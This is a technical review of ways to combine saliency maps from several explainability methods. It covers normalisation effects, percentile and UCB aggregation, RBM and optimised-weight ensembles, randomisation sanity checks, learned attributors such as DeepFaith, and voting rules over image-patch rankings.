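- Rank matching keeps only the order of the pixels and gives every map the same bell-shaped distribution of values. Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, used it to average many methods' maps of barley grains.

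The choice can completely change the result. Suppose one map gives five pixels the scores 0, 1, 2, 3 and 100, and a second map gives them 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The average of the two maps is then:

| Normalisation | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 50 |
| Min-max | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Standardisation | 0.44 | 0.10 | −0.24 | −0.58 | 0.29 |
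| Robust standardisation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| Rank matching | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Depending on the normalisation, pixel 5 comes first by a wide margin, ties for first, comes second or ties with every other pixel, although the two base maps never change. Under min-max scaling, the outlier squeezes the first map's other scores into a range of 0.03, so the second map alone determines the order of pixels 1 to 4. Under robust standardisation, the outlier doesn't affect the median or interquartile range, so it stays very large after scaling and dominates the average. "Robust" describes the statistics used for scaling and doesn't mean that the aggregate resists outliers. Rank matching discards the outlier's size, which loses useful information if the pixel really did matter thirty times as much as the next one.

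The table omits second-moment scaling because under the mean it orders the pixels exactly as standardisation does. Subtracting a constant from a whole base map lowers every pixel of the average by the same amount, so their order stays the same. With a percentile, a maximum or a minimum, shifting one map can change which map supplies the value at a given pixel, so these rules depend on where each map's zero is set as well as on its scale.

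### Seven scores at one pixel

Suppose that seven normalised maps all give pixel A a value of 1.0. Four of them give pixel B a value of 2.5, and the other three give it −0.8.

| Rule | Pixel A | Pixel B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.09 | B |
| Median (50th percentile) | 1.00 | 2.50 | B |
| 40th percentile | 1.00 | 0.52 | A |
| Lower quartile (25th percentile) | 1.00 | −0.80 | A |
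| Mean minus half a standard deviation | 1.00 | 0.27 | A |

The mean includes every map's score, so very high scores can outweigh low ones. The median falls within the majority of four however far away the other three scores are, so B would keep its 2.5 even if those three were −50. With seven maps, the lower quartile lies halfway between the second-lowest and third-lowest scores, so a pixel needs high scores from at least six maps to get a high value. The 40th percentile lies between the third-lowest and fourth-lowest scores, which for B are the top of the low group and the bottom of the high group.

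Each of these rules is the best summary of the seven scores under some definition of error. As Bhatt and colleagues note, the mean minimises the sum of squared distances to the base maps and the median minimises the sum of absolute distances. Other percentiles make errors in one direction more expensive. The $q$-th quantile at a pixel is the value $m$ that minimises

$$\sum_{j=1}^{J}\Big[q\,\max(z_j - m,\,0) + (1-q)\,\max(m - z_j,\,0)\Big]$$

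where $z_j$ is the score from map $j$. For the lower quartile, $q = 0.25$, so scoring a pixel higher than a map does costs three times as much as scoring it lower by the same amount. Someone who chooses the lower quartile is in effect saying that a false highlight is three times as bad as a missed one.

The last rule in the table comes from Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods for choosing which experiment to run next. One standard strategy there picks the option with the highest upper confidence bound (UCB), which is its predicted value plus a multiple of the uncertainty. Applied to saliency maps, the rule is

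$$\text{UCB}_i = \bar{z}_i + \beta\,\sigma_i$$

where $\bar{z}_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the seven scores at pixel $i$. In an experiment, a positive $\beta$ makes sense because trying an uncertain option teaches the experimenter something. A saliency map has no next trial, so there is no such reason to favour pixels on which the methods disagree. With a negative $\beta$ the rule becomes a lower bound and penalises disagreement. In the example, the two means are so close that any $\beta$ below about −0.05 puts A first.

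When the maps have been standardised and many means are negative, subtracting the standard deviation is safer than dividing by it, as AGG-Var does. Dividing a negative mean by a larger standard deviation moves the score up towards zero, so greater disagreement between the maps raises the score at those pixels.

UCB and the percentiles use the disagreement between maps, but the finished map doesn't show it. B's score of 0.27 looks the same as the score of a pixel that got 0.27 in all seven maps. A reader needs the standard deviations to distinguish a pixel whose scores vary widely from one that is mildly important in every map.

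A pixel's score can also vary widely between maps without putting its importance in doubt. In *REPEAT*, Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues (2024) give the example of two pixels scored 5.6 ± 0.1 and 5.6 ± 1.2, where anything above 2 counts as important. Both pixels are clearly important, but UCB with $\beta = -0.5$ would cut the second to 5.0 and rank it below one scored 5.2 ± 0.1. Wickstrøm and colleagues instead mark each pixel as important or not in each of ten repeated maps. Their work explains an image's internal representation rather than a class prediction. Their usual threshold is the map's own mean, which is zero in a standardised map. With that threshold, A is important in all seven maps of the seven-map example and B in four.

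### How large the gains were

For the mean, the lower quartile and the best-known UCB setting, Mahlau and Nolde obtained these insertion scores on ImageNet:

| Rule | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 0.3713 |
| Mean | 0.3808 |
| UCB, $\beta = -0.5$ | 0.3896 |

The deletion scores were nearly equal, and no percentile beat the mean on insertion. Among the percentiles, the 40th did best on insertion and the 10th did best on deletion. With seven maps, the 10th percentile lies between a pixel's lowest and second-lowest scores. A reader who wants a percentile map therefore has to choose which measure to favour.

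The UCB rule gained 0.0088 over the mean, or 2.3%. Petsiuk and colleagues' best and worst methods differed by about 0.065, though on a different network. Sampling error could be about as large as the UCB rule's gain. *A Robust Unsupervised Ensemble of Feature-Based Explanations using Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (Borisov, Meier and colleagues, 2021) reports insertion scores with standard deviations of 0.26 to 0.42 across images in a test on small photographs. If the standard deviation on ImageNet is 0.3, the standard error of a mean over 2,000 images is $0.3/\sqrt{2000} \approx 0.007$. The difference between two rules on the same images should have a smaller error, because an image that is easy for one rule is usually easy for the other, so the gain may well be real, though small.

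Mahlau and Nolde also tuned their choices on ImageNet. The best of several settings normally looks slightly better on the data used to choose it than on other data, and a gain of 0.0088 is small enough that this effect could explain much of it. The results also come from a single, fairly small network, ResNet18. *Does Explainability Transfer?* found that rankings of saliency methods did not carry over between convolutional networks and vision transformers, and the same may be true of rankings of combination rules.

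It may seem odd that UCB beat the mean when no percentile did, since the two rules are close relatives. If the scores at a pixel followed a normal distribution, the mean minus half a standard deviation would estimate the 31st percentile. One possible reason is that percentiles are noisy in small ensembles. A percentile of seven scores depends on only one or two of them once they are in order, while the mean and standard deviation use all seven. For $n$ independent normal scores with variance $\sigma^2$, the large-sample variances of the two estimates are

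$$\text{Var}(\bar{z} - 0.5s) \approx 1.13\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}, \qquad \text{Var}(\text{31st percentile}) \approx 1.72\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

where $s$ is the sample standard deviation. The percentile would need about one and a half times as many maps to be equally precise. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give a similar figure for averages over retrained models, where the median needs about 1.57 times as many models as the mean. They prefer the median only when the scores have heavy tails or some of the models may be corrupted. Seven different methods are not independent draws from one distribution, so these ratios are only a rough guide.

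Mahlau and Nolde also found that adding weak base methods lowered the score. A low percentile protects against a map that wrongly highlights a pixel, but not against maps that wrongly miss one. If two bad maps out of seven miss a pixel that the other five rightly highlight, the lower quartile at that pixel falls.

### Learning which maps to trust

Borisov and colleagues tried to reduce the influence of weak maps by estimating from the maps themselves how far each one can be trusted. They used a restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM), a small network with a layer of visible units, here one per base map, and a layer of hidden units, here just one. The hidden unit stands for whether the pixel is truly important. Training adjusts the weights so that the patterns of scores found in the maps become probable. The aggregate is then the probability that the hidden unit is on:

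$$P(\text{important} \mid z_1,\dots,z_J) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-b - \sum_j w_j z_j\big)}$$

A map that tends to be high when the others are high gets a large weight $w_j$, and a map unrelated to the rest gets a weight near zero. Because the logistic function preserves order, an RBM that uses one set of weights for the whole image ranks the pixels as a weighted sum of the maps would. Its ranking differs from that of the mean only through the choice of weights.

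The theory comes from *A Deep Learning Approach to Unsupervised Ensemble Learning* (2016), in which Shaham, Cheng and colleagues proved that an RBM with one hidden unit is equivalent to Dawid and Skene's 1979 model for combining several people's judgements without knowing the right answers. Given enough data and at least three voters, none guessing at random, the model recovers the true probabilities. But the proof assumes that the voters' errors are independent given the true answer, and saliency methods seldom meet this condition. Of the seven that Borisov and colleagues combined in their main test, all but LIME work by passing signals back through the network. The RBM treats noise shared by those six as agreement and gives them more weight. Borisov and colleagues argue that violating the assumption does little harm in practice, whereas Shaham and colleagues used a deeper network for voters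 with strongly dependent errors.

A trained RBM may also return an inverted map, because swapping the labels "important" and "unimportant" fits the data equally well. Shaham and colleagues settle the direction by comparing the result with a majority vote. Borisov and colleagues compare the map's top and bottom 5% of pixels with those of the plain mean and invert the map if they strongly disagree. Alternatively, they score both versions on the chosen quality measure and keep the better one, which gives the RBM an advantage in any comparison on that measure.

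The aggregates were tested on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, again with a ResNet18. The ensembles included the original image as an extra "map". IROF is Rieger and Hansen's segment-removal score.

| Map | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | IROF (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Mean | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
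| AGG-Var | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| RBM, direction set by the mean | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| RBM, direction set by the score | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.76 |

The RBM was clearly better than the mean on deletion and slightly worse on insertion. Borisov and colleagues suspect the insertion result suffered because they discarded all negative scores before combining the maps. The RBM did not clearly beat the best single method on any of the three measures, but no single method was best on all three. LIME was 0.04 worse than the best single method on deletion, and Integrated Gradients was 0.14 worse on insertion. The RBM with its direction set by the mean matched the best single method on deletion and was 0.04 worse on insertion.

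With 10,000 images, the standard error of each average score is only about 0.003, so chance can't explain the RBM's lead of 0.06 over the mean on deletion. But a later attempt to reproduce the RBM's deletion scores failed. The result may depend on details of training or normalisation, and it is not a safe reason to prefer the RBM.

Borisov and colleagues also added fifteen maps of random noise to five real ones. The RBM's maps still looked clear, while those of the mean and AGG-Var became noisy. The theory predicts this, since random maps are unrelated to the others and get almost no weight. A median would have failed too, because it is robust to bad maps only while they are a minority. But they compared the results by eye on a few images, and random noise is the easiest kind of bad map to detect. If several maps all followed the edges of objects, they would agree with one another, and the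 RBM would give them high weight.

### Maximum, minimum and average

The extreme percentiles are the maximum, which is high at a pixel if any map scores that pixel highly, and the minimum, which is high only if every map does. Hryniewska-Guzik, Sawicki and Biecek (2024), in *NormEnsembleXAI*, compared both with the average under three normalisations. They combined saliency maps from twelve methods, computed for a ResNet-18 on 500 ImageNet images with object outlines.

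The table gives four of their five measures. Pixel flipping is similar to the deletion score. Class similarity measures how closely the map resembles the map for another, randomly chosen class, so a lower value means the map is more specific to its class. Sparseness is higher when the map's weight is concentrated in fewer pixels, and the pointing game measures how often the top pixel falls on the object.

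| Normalisation and rule | Pixel flipping (lower is better) | Class similarity (lower is better) | Sparseness | Pointing game (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised, maximum | 0.022 | 0.590 | 0.359 | 0.670 |
| Standardised, minimum | 0.058 | 0.631 | 0.304 | 0.638 |
| Standardised, average | 0.023 | 0.107 | 0.462 | 0.790 |
| Robust, maximum | 0.064 | 0.480 | 0.778 | 0.750 |
| Robust, minimum | 0.072 | 0.503 | 0.823 | 0.635 |
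| Robust, average | 0.061 | 0.344 | 0.728 | 0.700 |

With ordinary standardisation, the average and the maximum scored equally well on pixel flipping, but the maximum gave much more similar maps for different classes. The minimum was worse than the average on all four measures. In a later talk, also called *NormEnsembleXAI*, Hryniewska-Guzik suggested the minimum for showing very salient regions. A pixel is bright in such a map only if all twelve methods rate it highly, so a dark pixel may mean only that one method missed it.

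Normalisation mattered as much as the rule. Switching from ordinary to robust standardisation raised the average's pixel-flipping score from 0.023 to 0.061 and its sparseness from 0.462 to 0.728. Both changes fit the five-pixel example above, where robust standardisation let one extreme value dominate. Second-moment scaling gave the average the same pixel-flipping score as ordinary standardisation, 0.023, as expected if both put the pixels in the same order.

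Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues recommend averaging but warn that scores of equal size and opposite sign cancel, as they can in SmoothGrad. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) proposes ranking the features by absolute value, averaging the ranks and adding a penalty when the methods disagree about the sign. A feature whose sign is disputed then keeps some of its importance. However, the combined map no longer distinguishes evidence for the prediction from evidence against it, so a reader still has to check the base maps to see what the methods disagree about.

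On every measure, at least one of the twelve single methods beat all the ensembles, but it was a different method each time. At pixel flipping, the average scored 0.023, much better than the single methods' mean of 0.051. Tětková and colleagues similarly found that the average beat a randomly chosen method on many measures for their barley grains. They call it a relatively safe choice for someone with little time to evaluate the methods.

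## Choosing weights to optimise a quality score

A weighted average can give poor methods less influence than a plain average does, but the weights must be chosen. Borisov and colleagues' RBM bases them on the agreement among the maps, which favours errors that several maps share. For each image, Decker and colleagues look for the weights that give the combined map the best stability or faithfulness score. Before combining the base maps, they take the absolute value of each one and divide it by its maximum, so all values lie between 0 and 1.

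### Quality measures as squared errors

The method works for any measure of the form

$$Q(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\|\gamma_1\phi - \gamma_2\|_2^2\,\big]$$

Here $\phi$ is the map written as a list of scores, $\gamma_1$ is a matrix that extracts some quantity from the map, and $\gamma_2$ is the value this quantity should have. Both $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ can be random. A lower quality score is better.

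Infidelity has this form, with $\gamma_1 = I^{\top}$ and $\gamma_2 = f(x) - f(x-I)$ for a random perturbation $I$. Average sensitivity also has this form if the distance is squared, with $\gamma_1$ the identity matrix and $\gamma_2 = \phi(x+\varepsilon)$ the map of a noisy copy of the image. Insertion and deletion scores don't fit, because they depend only on the order of the pixels.

### The quadratic program

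Let the $k$ base maps be the columns of a matrix $\Phi$, so that $\Phi\omega$ is their mixture with weights $\omega$. The weights are non-negative and sum to one. The error of the mixture is therefore the same mixture of the individual maps' errors:

$$\gamma_1\Phi\omega - \gamma_2 = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\omega_i\,(\gamma_1\phi^i - \gamma_2) = \Gamma\omega$$

Column $i$ of $\Gamma$ is the error of map $i$. For average sensitivity, it is the change in map $i$ when noise is added, $\phi^i(x) - \phi^i(x+\varepsilon)$. Squaring and averaging gives

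$$\min_{\omega}\ \omega^{\top}A\,\omega \quad\text{with}\quad A = \mathbb{E}[\Gamma^{\top}\Gamma],\quad \omega_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_i \omega_i = 1$$

This is a convex quadratic program, so every local minimum is global, and standard software solves it quickly. With seven maps, $A$ is a 7 × 7 matrix however many pixels the image has. Its diagonal entries are the scores of the single maps, and its off-diagonal entries measure whether two maps tend to err in the same direction.

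The earlier two-pixel model, which computes $2a + b$ at $a = b = 1$, illustrates the program. Each perturbation blacks out one pixel, so the right scores are (2, 1). The example omits the rescaling to keep the numbers simple.

| Map | Scores | Errors | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First map | (3, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.500 |
| Second map | (1, 0) | (−1, −1) | 1.000 |
| Plain mean | (2, 0.5) | (0, −0.5) | 0.125 |
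| Weights 0.6 and 0.4 | (2.2, 0.6) | (0.2, −0.4) | 0.100 |

The best weight for the first map is $(A_{22} - A_{12})/(A_{11} + A_{22} - 2A_{12}) = 1.5/2.5 = 0.6$. Mixing helps here because the two maps err in opposite directions on the first pixel. If the second map were (5, 1), both maps would overestimate that pixel's importance, and the program would give the first map all the weight. The plain mean would then have an infidelity of 2, four times that of the first map.

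To optimise two measures together, one adds their matrices. Decker and colleagues recommend combining infidelity and average sensitivity this way as the default, after scaling the two matrices to a comparable size.

### What the guarantees cover

The exact optimum can't be worse than the best single map or the plain mean, because the allowed choices include putting all the weight on one map and weighting all maps equally. This holds only for the measure that the program optimises.

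Decker and colleagues also extend the error decomposition for averages to weighted mixtures, giving a mixture's score as the weighted mean of its members' scores minus the spread of the maps. This formula is correct for infidelity, where every map has the same target, but not for average sensitivity, where each map has its own. Two different maps that never change under noise both have a sensitivity of zero, so the formula would give their mixture a negative score, which is impossible. For sensitivity, the formula should instead subtract the spread in how the maps change. For example, if noise raises a pixel's score by 0.1 in one map and lowers it by 0.1 in another, the pixel's average score doesn't change. The guarantee against the best single map doesn't rely on this formula.

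In practice, one has to estimate $A$ from $m$ random perturbations, and the resulting weights $\hat\omega$ may suit those perturbations better than others. Decker and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$Q(\phi^{\hat\omega}) - \min_{\omega} Q(\phi^{\omega}) \le C\sqrt{\frac{4\ln(16k/\delta)}{m}}$$

The bound on the loss shrinks with the square root of $m$, so halving it takes four times as many perturbations, and it grows only slowly with the number of maps. But it is too loose to help at $m = 50$, the number Decker and colleagues used. Their constant $C$ is at least $5c$, where $c$ is the largest squared error that any base map can have. With seven maps and 95% confidence, the bound is therefore at least $3.9c$, though the loss can never exceed $c$. The bound doesn't fall below $c$ until about 770 perturbations. The evidence that 50 are enough comes from their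 experiments, where they scored the finished maps on 200 new perturbations.

### Results on stability

The stability test combined seven gradient-based methods on 500 ImageNet images. The table gives average sensitivity, where lower is better. Guided Backpropagation could not be applied to MLP-Mixer, which has no convolutions.

| Map | VGG16 | AlexNet | ResNet18 | MobileNetV2 | MLP-Mixer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
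| Guided Backpropagation | 0.515 | 0.430 | 0.483 | 0.832 | – |
| VarGrad | 0.599 | 0.571 | 0.553 | 0.747 | 0.554 |
| Plain mean | 0.596 | 0.480 | 0.529 | 0.586 | 0.663 |
| Weights for faithfulness | 0.644 | 0.535 | 0.471 | 0.792 | 0.696 |
| Joint weights | 0.456 | 0.364 | 0.427 | 0.536 | 0.483 |
| Weights for stability | 0.424 | 0.349 | 0.410 | 0.505 | 0.473 |

On VGG16, weights chosen for stability gave 29% lower sensitivity than the plain mean and 18% lower than Guided Backpropagation, the best single method there. On every network except MobileNetV2, at least one single method had lower sensitivity than the plain mean. Weights chosen for faithfulness (low infidelity) gave less stable maps than the plain mean on four of the five networks, so improving one property can worsen the other. Weights chosen for both properties jointly avoided most of this loss.

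The program holds the weights fixed while the image changes. Explaining the altered image from scratch would produce new weights, which could change the map more than the program accounts for.

Stability weights are also slow to compute because all seven methods have to generate new maps for each noisy copy. They took 22.6 seconds per image on VGG16, compared with 0.8 seconds for faithfulness weights.

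### Results on faithfulness

For the faithfulness test, Decker and colleagues used a partly different set of seven methods, including Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM. Each perturbation blurred a random 20% of the image. The table gives infidelity, where lower is again better. DeiT and Swin are vision transformers.

| Map | DenseNet121 | ResNet18 | MobileNetV2 | DeiT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
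| Best single method | 2.604 | 2.916 | 0.478 | 0.385 | 0.367 |
| Plain mean | 2.661 | 2.928 | 0.479 | 0.449 | 0.377 |
| Weights for stability | 2.678 | 2.956 | 0.483 | 0.407 | 0.366 |
| Joint weights | 2.514 | 2.729 | 0.467 | 0.339 | 0.341 |
| Weights for faithfulness | 2.390 | 2.595 | 0.443 | 0.335 | 0.335 |

The plain mean scored worse than the best single method on all five networks, though only slightly on two. The best method was SmoothGrad on three networks and Grad-CAM on the other two, so a user would not have known in advance which to pick. Weights optimised for faithfulness beat it by 7 to 13%. They also gave the lowest infidelity on CIFAR-10 and on three sets of medical images.

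Decker and colleagues also measured faithfulness correlation, which Bhatt and colleagues introduced. It is the correlation, over many perturbations, between the total score of the altered pixels and the change in the model's output. Weights optimised for faithfulness gave the highest correlation on every network, but the lead varied. On DeiT the correlation was 0.372, against 0.311 for the best single method and 0.237 for the plain mean. On MobileNetV2 it was 0.325, against 0.319 for Grad-CAM. The highest correlation on any of the five networks was 0.481, so even the optimised maps explained at most about 23% of the variance in the output changes.

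### Scores that the weights did not optimise

A method that minimises infidelity should do well on infidelity. Sarpong and Commey describe a similar case, in which methods that guarantee their scores add up to the change in output trivially pass a test of that property. Testing on new perturbations rules out overfitting to the first 50, but the method is still being evaluated on the quantity it was designed to minimise.

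Decker and colleagues therefore tried further measures on ResNet18. Some were similar to the original ones, such as infidelity with black instead of blur in the perturbations, which was 2.82 with faithfulness weights and 3.16 with the plain mean. ROAD, the removal test of Rong and colleagues, is more independent of the original measures. For ROAD, the table gives the average change in the model's score for the correct class over nine removal levels, from 10% to 90% of the pixels. A more negative change is better.

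| Map | Average ROAD score |
|---|---|
| Weights for stability | −10.37 |
| Joint weights | −10.25 |
| VarGrad | −9.84 |
| Guided Backpropagation | −9.77 |
| Plain mean | −9.57 |
| Weights for faithfulness | −9.50 |

Weights chosen for one faithfulness measure did slightly worse than equal weights on another. They did better than equal weights up to 40% removal and worse from 50% onwards. Weights chosen for stability, without using the model's output, did best. Smoothness may be part of the reason. A mixture that resists noise may well be smoother, and Song and colleagues found that blurring usually improves a map's ROAD score.

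### Maps that ignore the model

If one of the base maps were the same for every image, the stability program would give it all the weight. Nobody would include such a map on purpose, but a base map can follow the image closely and still depend very little on the model.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested for this by replacing a network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output, and comparing each new map with the original. A map that depends on what the network learned should change. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but Guided Backpropagation maps stayed the same on every network and dataset they tested, even when all the layers were random. These maps look much like the output of an edge detector. When the researchers trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts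 of the image, such as most of a handwritten digit.

Guided Backpropagation was also the most stable single method on three of the five networks in Decker and colleagues' test. Some of that stability may arise because its maps reflect the image instead of the model. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that methods of this kind do well on other measures but can't help users understand a model's behaviour.

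Decker and colleagues take absolute values before mixing the maps, which makes the problem worse. Adebayo and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input lost their original pattern of signs almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, while the sizes of the scores stayed similar. Discarding the signs therefore removes the part of these maps that changed most clearly with the model.

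The ensemble in the faithfulness test included a comparable member, Eigen-CAM, which uses a layer's activations and ignores the target class. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) reports that Eigen-CAM's maps barely change when the network's final classifying layers are randomised. Infidelity offers some protection, since Eigen-CAM scored poorly on that metric and the program was therefore unlikely to give it much weight.

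Decker and colleagues define a randomisation measure in an appendix but report no results for it, so whether the optimised maps pass a randomisation test remains unknown. The measure has a minus sign so that a larger change counts as better. They argue that it belongs to their class of squared errors, but it doesn't, because an average squared error can't be negative. The minus sign also makes the problem concave, so a single map would always be among the best answers and mixing could never improve on it. More generally, they acknowledge that a weakness common to all the base methods could compromise the mixture, and they recommend a diverse set.

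Their other experiments show that the method can improve stability without Guided Backpropagation, though the ResNet18 scores probably depend a good deal on it. On 100 images with ResNet18, a mixture of VarGrad and DeepLift, another gradient-based method, had a sensitivity of 0.52. Adding Guided Backpropagation lowered it to 0.43, and adding four more methods lowered it only to 0.41. In tests without Guided Backpropagation, weights chosen for stability still beat the plain mean, scoring 0.473 against 0.663 on MLP-Mixer and 0.491 against 0.553 on CIFAR-10.

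A randomisation test is not a complete check either, and its result can depend on the measure used to compare the maps. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG16 and found that the maps from one method, SplitLRP, had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals, but a structural similarity of only 0.45 to 0.56. Testing each base method and leaving out those that fail badly would still be an easy precaution.

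### How the weights vary

The joint weights differed greatly between images, covering nearly the whole range from 0 to 1 for most methods, and different networks favoured different methods. Decker and colleagues take this as evidence that no single method explains every prediction well. Because the weights vary between images, two optimised maps for the same network may come from quite different methods.

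Some of the variation in the weights made sense. One experiment combined six versions of LIME that differed in their superpixels and in how strongly they limited the number of highlighted regions. The program gave more weight to the sparse versions when the object filled less than 20% of the picture than when it filled more than 60%.

They also show examples in which the base maps highlight different parts of an object and the mixture covers them all. They consider the mixture more convincing, but a reader who sees only the mixture can't tell that the methods disagreed. In other examples, the program dropped maps that had visibly failed. Publishing the weights would let readers distinguish these cases, because a weight near 1 means that the program selected one map, while several moderate weights mean that it blended several maps.

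### Aggregating for simplicity

Bhatt and colleagues had earlier proposed choosing weights to keep sensitivity low. They proved that a mixture is at most as sensitive as the weighted mean of its members, and concluded that the best choice puts all the weight on one map. But that choice minimises their upper bound, not necessarily the sensitivity itself. On VGG16, the mixture had a sensitivity of 0.424, lower than the best single map's 0.515.

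They also aimed for low complexity, on the grounds that people can't take in too many features at once. If $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total absolute score, the complexity of a map is the entropy

$$-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

which is zero when one feature has all the weight. Plain averaging can raise it. The maps (−1, 0) and (0, 1) both have a complexity of zero, but their average, (−0.5, 0.5), has the highest value possible for two features, $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

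Bhatt and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first moves between the base maps and their mean one feature at a time, keeping only changes that lower the complexity. The second repeatedly takes pairs of maps and finds their least complex mixture. On one image of a handwritten digit, the best single map had a complexity of 3.688, compared with 3.575 for the first method and 3.208 for the second.

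Entropy is concave, so a mixture of non-negative maps is at least as complex as the simplest of them. The pairwise method's gain must therefore come from cancellation between scores of opposite sign. For example, the maps (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) average to (1, 0), which has a complexity of zero. The second feature has disappeared, although both methods gave it a substantial score and disagreed only about its direction.

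To make explanations more stable, they averaged over similar inputs instead of methods. They took a weighted average of the Shapley values (each feature's average contribution over every order in which features can be added) of an input's nearest neighbours, with more weight on closer neighbours. Average sensitivity fell from 0.16 to 0.07 on census data and from 0.47 to 0.31 on hospital records, although complexity rose from 2.33 to 2.61 on the hospital records. The averaged explanation partly describes the model's predictions for other people, so it could miss what is unusual about the person in question.

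### Learned combinations since 2025

More recent work uses learned or adjustable weights in other ways. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) weights each reference image in Integrated Gradients by its estimated suitability, instead of the usual equal weighting, and reports better deletion scores on convolutional networks and transformers. *MESD* (2026) uses a weighted mixture of methods such as SHAP and LIME to measure whether explanations are equally good for different groups of people. The user can set the weights or optimise them.

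Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, go further and train a separate network to produce the maps:

1. Apply many existing methods to each training input, 14 of them for images.
2. Remove near-duplicates, so that a family of similar methods doesn't dominate.
3. Score the remaining maps on ten faithfulness measures, including insertion, deletion and infidelity, and discard any map that falls below a chosen quantile on any of them.
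4. Train the network to imitate the surviving maps, then gradually switch to training it directly to predict how the model responds to perturbations.

DeepFaith was ranked against the single methods on each of the ten measures, for 12 combinations of model and dataset covering images, text and tables. It had the best average rank on ten combinations and tied for best on the other two. With a ResNet50 on ImageNet, its average rank was 3.3, and the next best method, LRP, had 4.5. Both stages of training contributed. On ImageNet with DeiT, the insertion score was 0.568 with both stages, 0.501 with imitation alone and 0.552 with direct training alone.

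The ranking uses the same ten measures as the filter, so it is even more circular than Decker and colleagues' main tests. LIME and KernelSHAP were also weak competitors, because they had only ten samples per image, whereas RISE uses thousands of masks. The comparison includes no plain average or optimised mixture, so it doesn't show whether training a network was better than combining the maps directly. Guo and colleagues also offer a proof that one map can be optimal on all ten measures, but it assumes that some map is best for every possible choice of perturbations. Shanklin and colleagues found that common faithfulness tests can favour opposite explanations, which suggests that this assumption will often be false.

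Once trained, DeepFaith no longer uses the model that it explains, so it takes only about 3 milliseconds per ImageNet image for DeiT, against 95 for Integrated Gradients. Randomising the model's weights or making an ordinary update to the model would therefore not change the maps until someone retrained DeepFaith.

For language models, the counterpart of a saliency map scores the earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) by their influence on the generated text. Removing tokens and measuring the effect is reliable but slow. Attention weights, which the model computes anyway, are a faster substitute, but each of the model's many attention heads weights the tokens differently, and a plain average over the heads has proved unreliable. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) learn a weight for each head from the results of token removals. Their method performed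 about as well as approaches that need many removals for every new text, with much less computation. When they used it to cut unimportant passages from the material given to a model, the model's answers to questions improved.

Other designs for language models combine different kinds of evidence. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik and Bastian, 2026) combines the influence of tokens on one another across layers, the curvature of the model's output, and the information lost when a token is masked. It reports attributions that are more faithful than those of existing methods and agree more closely with human annotations. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) normalises three sets of word scores and takes their mean or maximum, without learning weights. It uses the result to guide the training of another model.

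## Voting over rankings of image patches

Voting uses only the order in which each map ranks the parts of an image, so it avoids the scaling problem of averages and percentiles. Like rank matching, it ignores how far apart the scores are. Bhatt and colleagues suggested voting over feature rankings in 2020, and Xu and colleagues have since tested it on images.

They ranked square patches of 14 × 14 pixels by the average score inside each patch. A 224 × 224 image has 256 patches, and their tests used the top 20, which cover about 8% of the image. The rankings came from ten attribution methods. Eight of these, including the plain gradient, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, pass signals back through the network. The other two, occlusion and feature ablation, remove parts of the input. The models were a ResNet-18 and a DenseNet-121, and the images came from ImageNet and three medical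 collections of blood cell, skin lesion and breast ultrasound images.

### Four voting rules

The Borda count gives a patch one point for every patch that a map ranks below it, and adds the points across all maps. This orders the patches by their average rank.

Reciprocal rank fusion (RRF), a method for combining search results, also gives points by position. In its usual form, a patch ranked $r$-th gets $1/(60+r)$ points, so the top positions count for more. Among 256 patches, moving up from 20th place to first is worth almost six times as much as moving up from last place to 200th.

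Kemeny-Young picks the ranking with the smallest total Kendall tau distance to the maps' rankings. The Kendall tau distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of patches that they put in opposite orders. Finding the Kemeny-Young ranking is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

The Schulze method compares patches two at a time. Patch A beats patch B if most maps rank A higher. A can also beat B through a chain of such wins, and a chain is as strong as its narrowest win. A finishes above B if its strongest chain to B is stronger than B's strongest chain to A. The chains affect the final ranking only when the pairwise majorities form a cycle.

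Suppose that three maps rank three patches in the order A, B, C and two maps rank them B, C, A.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | A 6 points, B 7, C 2 | B, A, C |
| RRF | A 0.0809, B 0.0812, C 0.0799 | B, A, C |
| Kemeny-Young | 4 disagreements for A, B, C; 5 for B, A, C | A, B, C |
| Schulze | A beats B 3–2 and C 3–2; B beats C 5–0 | A, B, C |

Borda puts B first because no map ranks it below second, while two maps put A last. Kemeny-Young and Schulze rank A above B, as most of the maps do. Under all four rules, the final ranking doesn't show that the maps split 3–2 over A and B but were unanimous about B and C. A partial order could leave A and B unranked relative to each other.

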